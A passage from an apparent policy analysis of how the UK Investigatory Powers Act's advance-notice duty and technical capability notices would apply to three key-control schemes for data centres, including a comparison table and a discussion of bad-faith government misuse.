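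None of these submissions names a product that a duty to give advance notice had delayed, although some operators had been under the older version of that duty for years. Secrecy partly explains the lack of examples. The closest thing to direct evidence is the Open Rights Group's belief that companies have held back changes because they feared a technical capability notice.

Advance notice seems most likely to do harm by deterring operators from developing key schemes. Writing a report costs little compared with building a data centre, but an operator might be put off by the prospect of spending a year on variant C, reporting it, and then being ordered to keep a spare key. The deterrent should be strong for changes that remove valuable access to data and slight for everything else.

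Lord Fox's amendment, in the House of Lords' *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL]* (2024), would have required the Home Secretary to consider harm to users from delay, and the desirability of encouraging innovation, before giving a notification notice. Section 258A as passed mentions neither. The Home Office could make its case more convincing by publishing how many changes operators report each year and how many lead to another notice.

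### The case for early warning

A warrant is of little use if the company that receives it has just lost the ability to comply. Katie Lam, the Conservative spokesperson in the June 2025 debate, said that access to data could be the difference between an attack happening and the authorities stopping it in time. Ministers also cited child sexual abuse. Both are real uses of the power, and a data centre full of customers' files could well hold evidence of either crime.

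Advance notice helps investigators even if the government doesn't try to stop the change. Suppose the police are investigating a customer of the data centre when the operator gives notice of variant C. They can apply for a warrant while the operator can still decrypt the files alone, and look for the same evidence on the suspect's devices. They can also agree with the operator how the keyholders will handle urgent warrants outside working hours, though the scheme's designers should settle that anyway. If the Home Office learned of the change only when a warrant failed, it would be too late for some of these steps.

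There is also a democratic argument for advance notice. Tugendhat told the Commons that Parliament could not "outsource" the security of the British people to technology firms on the American west coast. His point applies with some force to variant C, in which private keyholders would decide whether the state could read evidence that a judge had authorised it to obtain. The designers may have good reasons for that arrangement, but an elected government can reasonably expect to hear of it before it begins.

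All this justifies a duty to give warning, but not every feature of section 258A. Companies' reports would help the police just as much if a judge had to approve the notice requiring them, as techUK proposed. The Home Office had argued that the burden on companies was likely to be small and that the notice involved no further intrusion on privacy. techUK replied that making companies disclose business plans to a government set a significant international precedent. Requiring a judge's approval would cause little delay, since the government gives the notice long before any particular change.

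The case is also much weaker for variant A, which leaves the police able to get everything they could get before.

### Results for the three variants

The table compares two situations. In the first, an established operator adds key control to a data centre that is already running. The operator serves more than 10,000 persons and has received a notification notice that names the cluster. In the second, a new company that has never answered a warrant builds key control into its first data centre and intends to serve more than 10,000 persons.

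| Variant | Added to a running data centre | In place from a new data centre's first day |
|---|---|---|
| A: limits on large jobs | Probably no duty to report, and no clear power to ban the scheme. The government might reserve some capacity. | No duty to report. The government's powers are much the same. |
| B: limits on altering the system | Duty to report if the operator needs the protected software to carry out warrants. A technical capability notice could then require an exception before launch. | No duty to report. A notice could require an exception, but the scheme could probably run during a review. |
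| C: shared decryption | Duty to report. A notice given in time would keep the scheme off during a review and could prevent it permanently. | No duty to report. The scheme could probably run during a review, though the operator might later have to provide access. |

A scheme that is in place from the first day escapes the duty to report, and the freeze probably would not stop it either. The freeze preserves only existing access, and a data centre that has not opened has no customers or stored data, so there is no access to preserve. If the Home Secretary gave the company a technical capability notice before opening day, the company could refer the notice for review and probably open with variant C running.

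The government might answer that the machines arrived with ordinary encryption software, so the company could have decrypted future customers' data until it installed the scheme. This argument is a little strained, but to guard against it, a careful company would install key control before connecting anything else. Even then, the company could lose the review and have to rebuild the system.

This advantage mostly disappears if an established operator builds the new data centre and moves its existing customers there, because the freeze could forbid the move.

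If the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becomes law, its supplier power could change several of these results, including the one for variant A.

### If the government acted in bad faith

So far the government has been trying to carry out warrants. A government acting lawfully has little reason to oppose variant A, and would usually want an exception from variant B or a guaranteed way to use variant C. It would have to explain why its demands were necessary and proportionate, and a judge would review its reasons.

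Key control is also meant to work against a government that abuses its powers, for instance by trying to run a very large job that the keyholders would refuse. Such a government could not openly use a technical capability notice for this, because the notice concerns access to data. But the government might use variant B as a pretext. The Home Secretary could claim that investigators needed the operator to be able to alter the cluster's software on its own. If the same software enforced the limit on large jobs, the operator could then remove the limit too.

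A Judicial Commissioner could detect this by asking how investigators had carried out past warrants at the data centre, and whether ordinary administrative tools would be enough. But the Commissioner would hear mainly the government's account, and the keyholders, who would have the strongest motive to object, might not know there was anything to object to.

Oversight can also fail without anyone conspiring to evade it. In the 2023 Lords debate, according to Hansard, Sharpe accepted that a case about TechEn, an MI5 computer environment, had outlined "widespread corporate failings" between MI5 and the Home Office. He stressed that the Tribunal had not found that MI5 misused the data, and he cited the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's investigations as evidence that the safeguards worked. The investigations did expose the failings, but a later investigation would be little use to keyholders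 if the computing job they were meant to prevent had already run.

Advance notice would be especially valuable to a dishonest government because it arrives before launch, when the government needs only to make the operator leave the scheme off. After launch, if the scheme is designed properly, the chips will not run a very large job without three approvals, whatever the government orders the operator to do. The government would then have to win over the keyholders, coerce them or replace the hardware.

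The government could also ask Parliament to ban key control altogether. With a majority it might well succeed, but it would have to try publicly.
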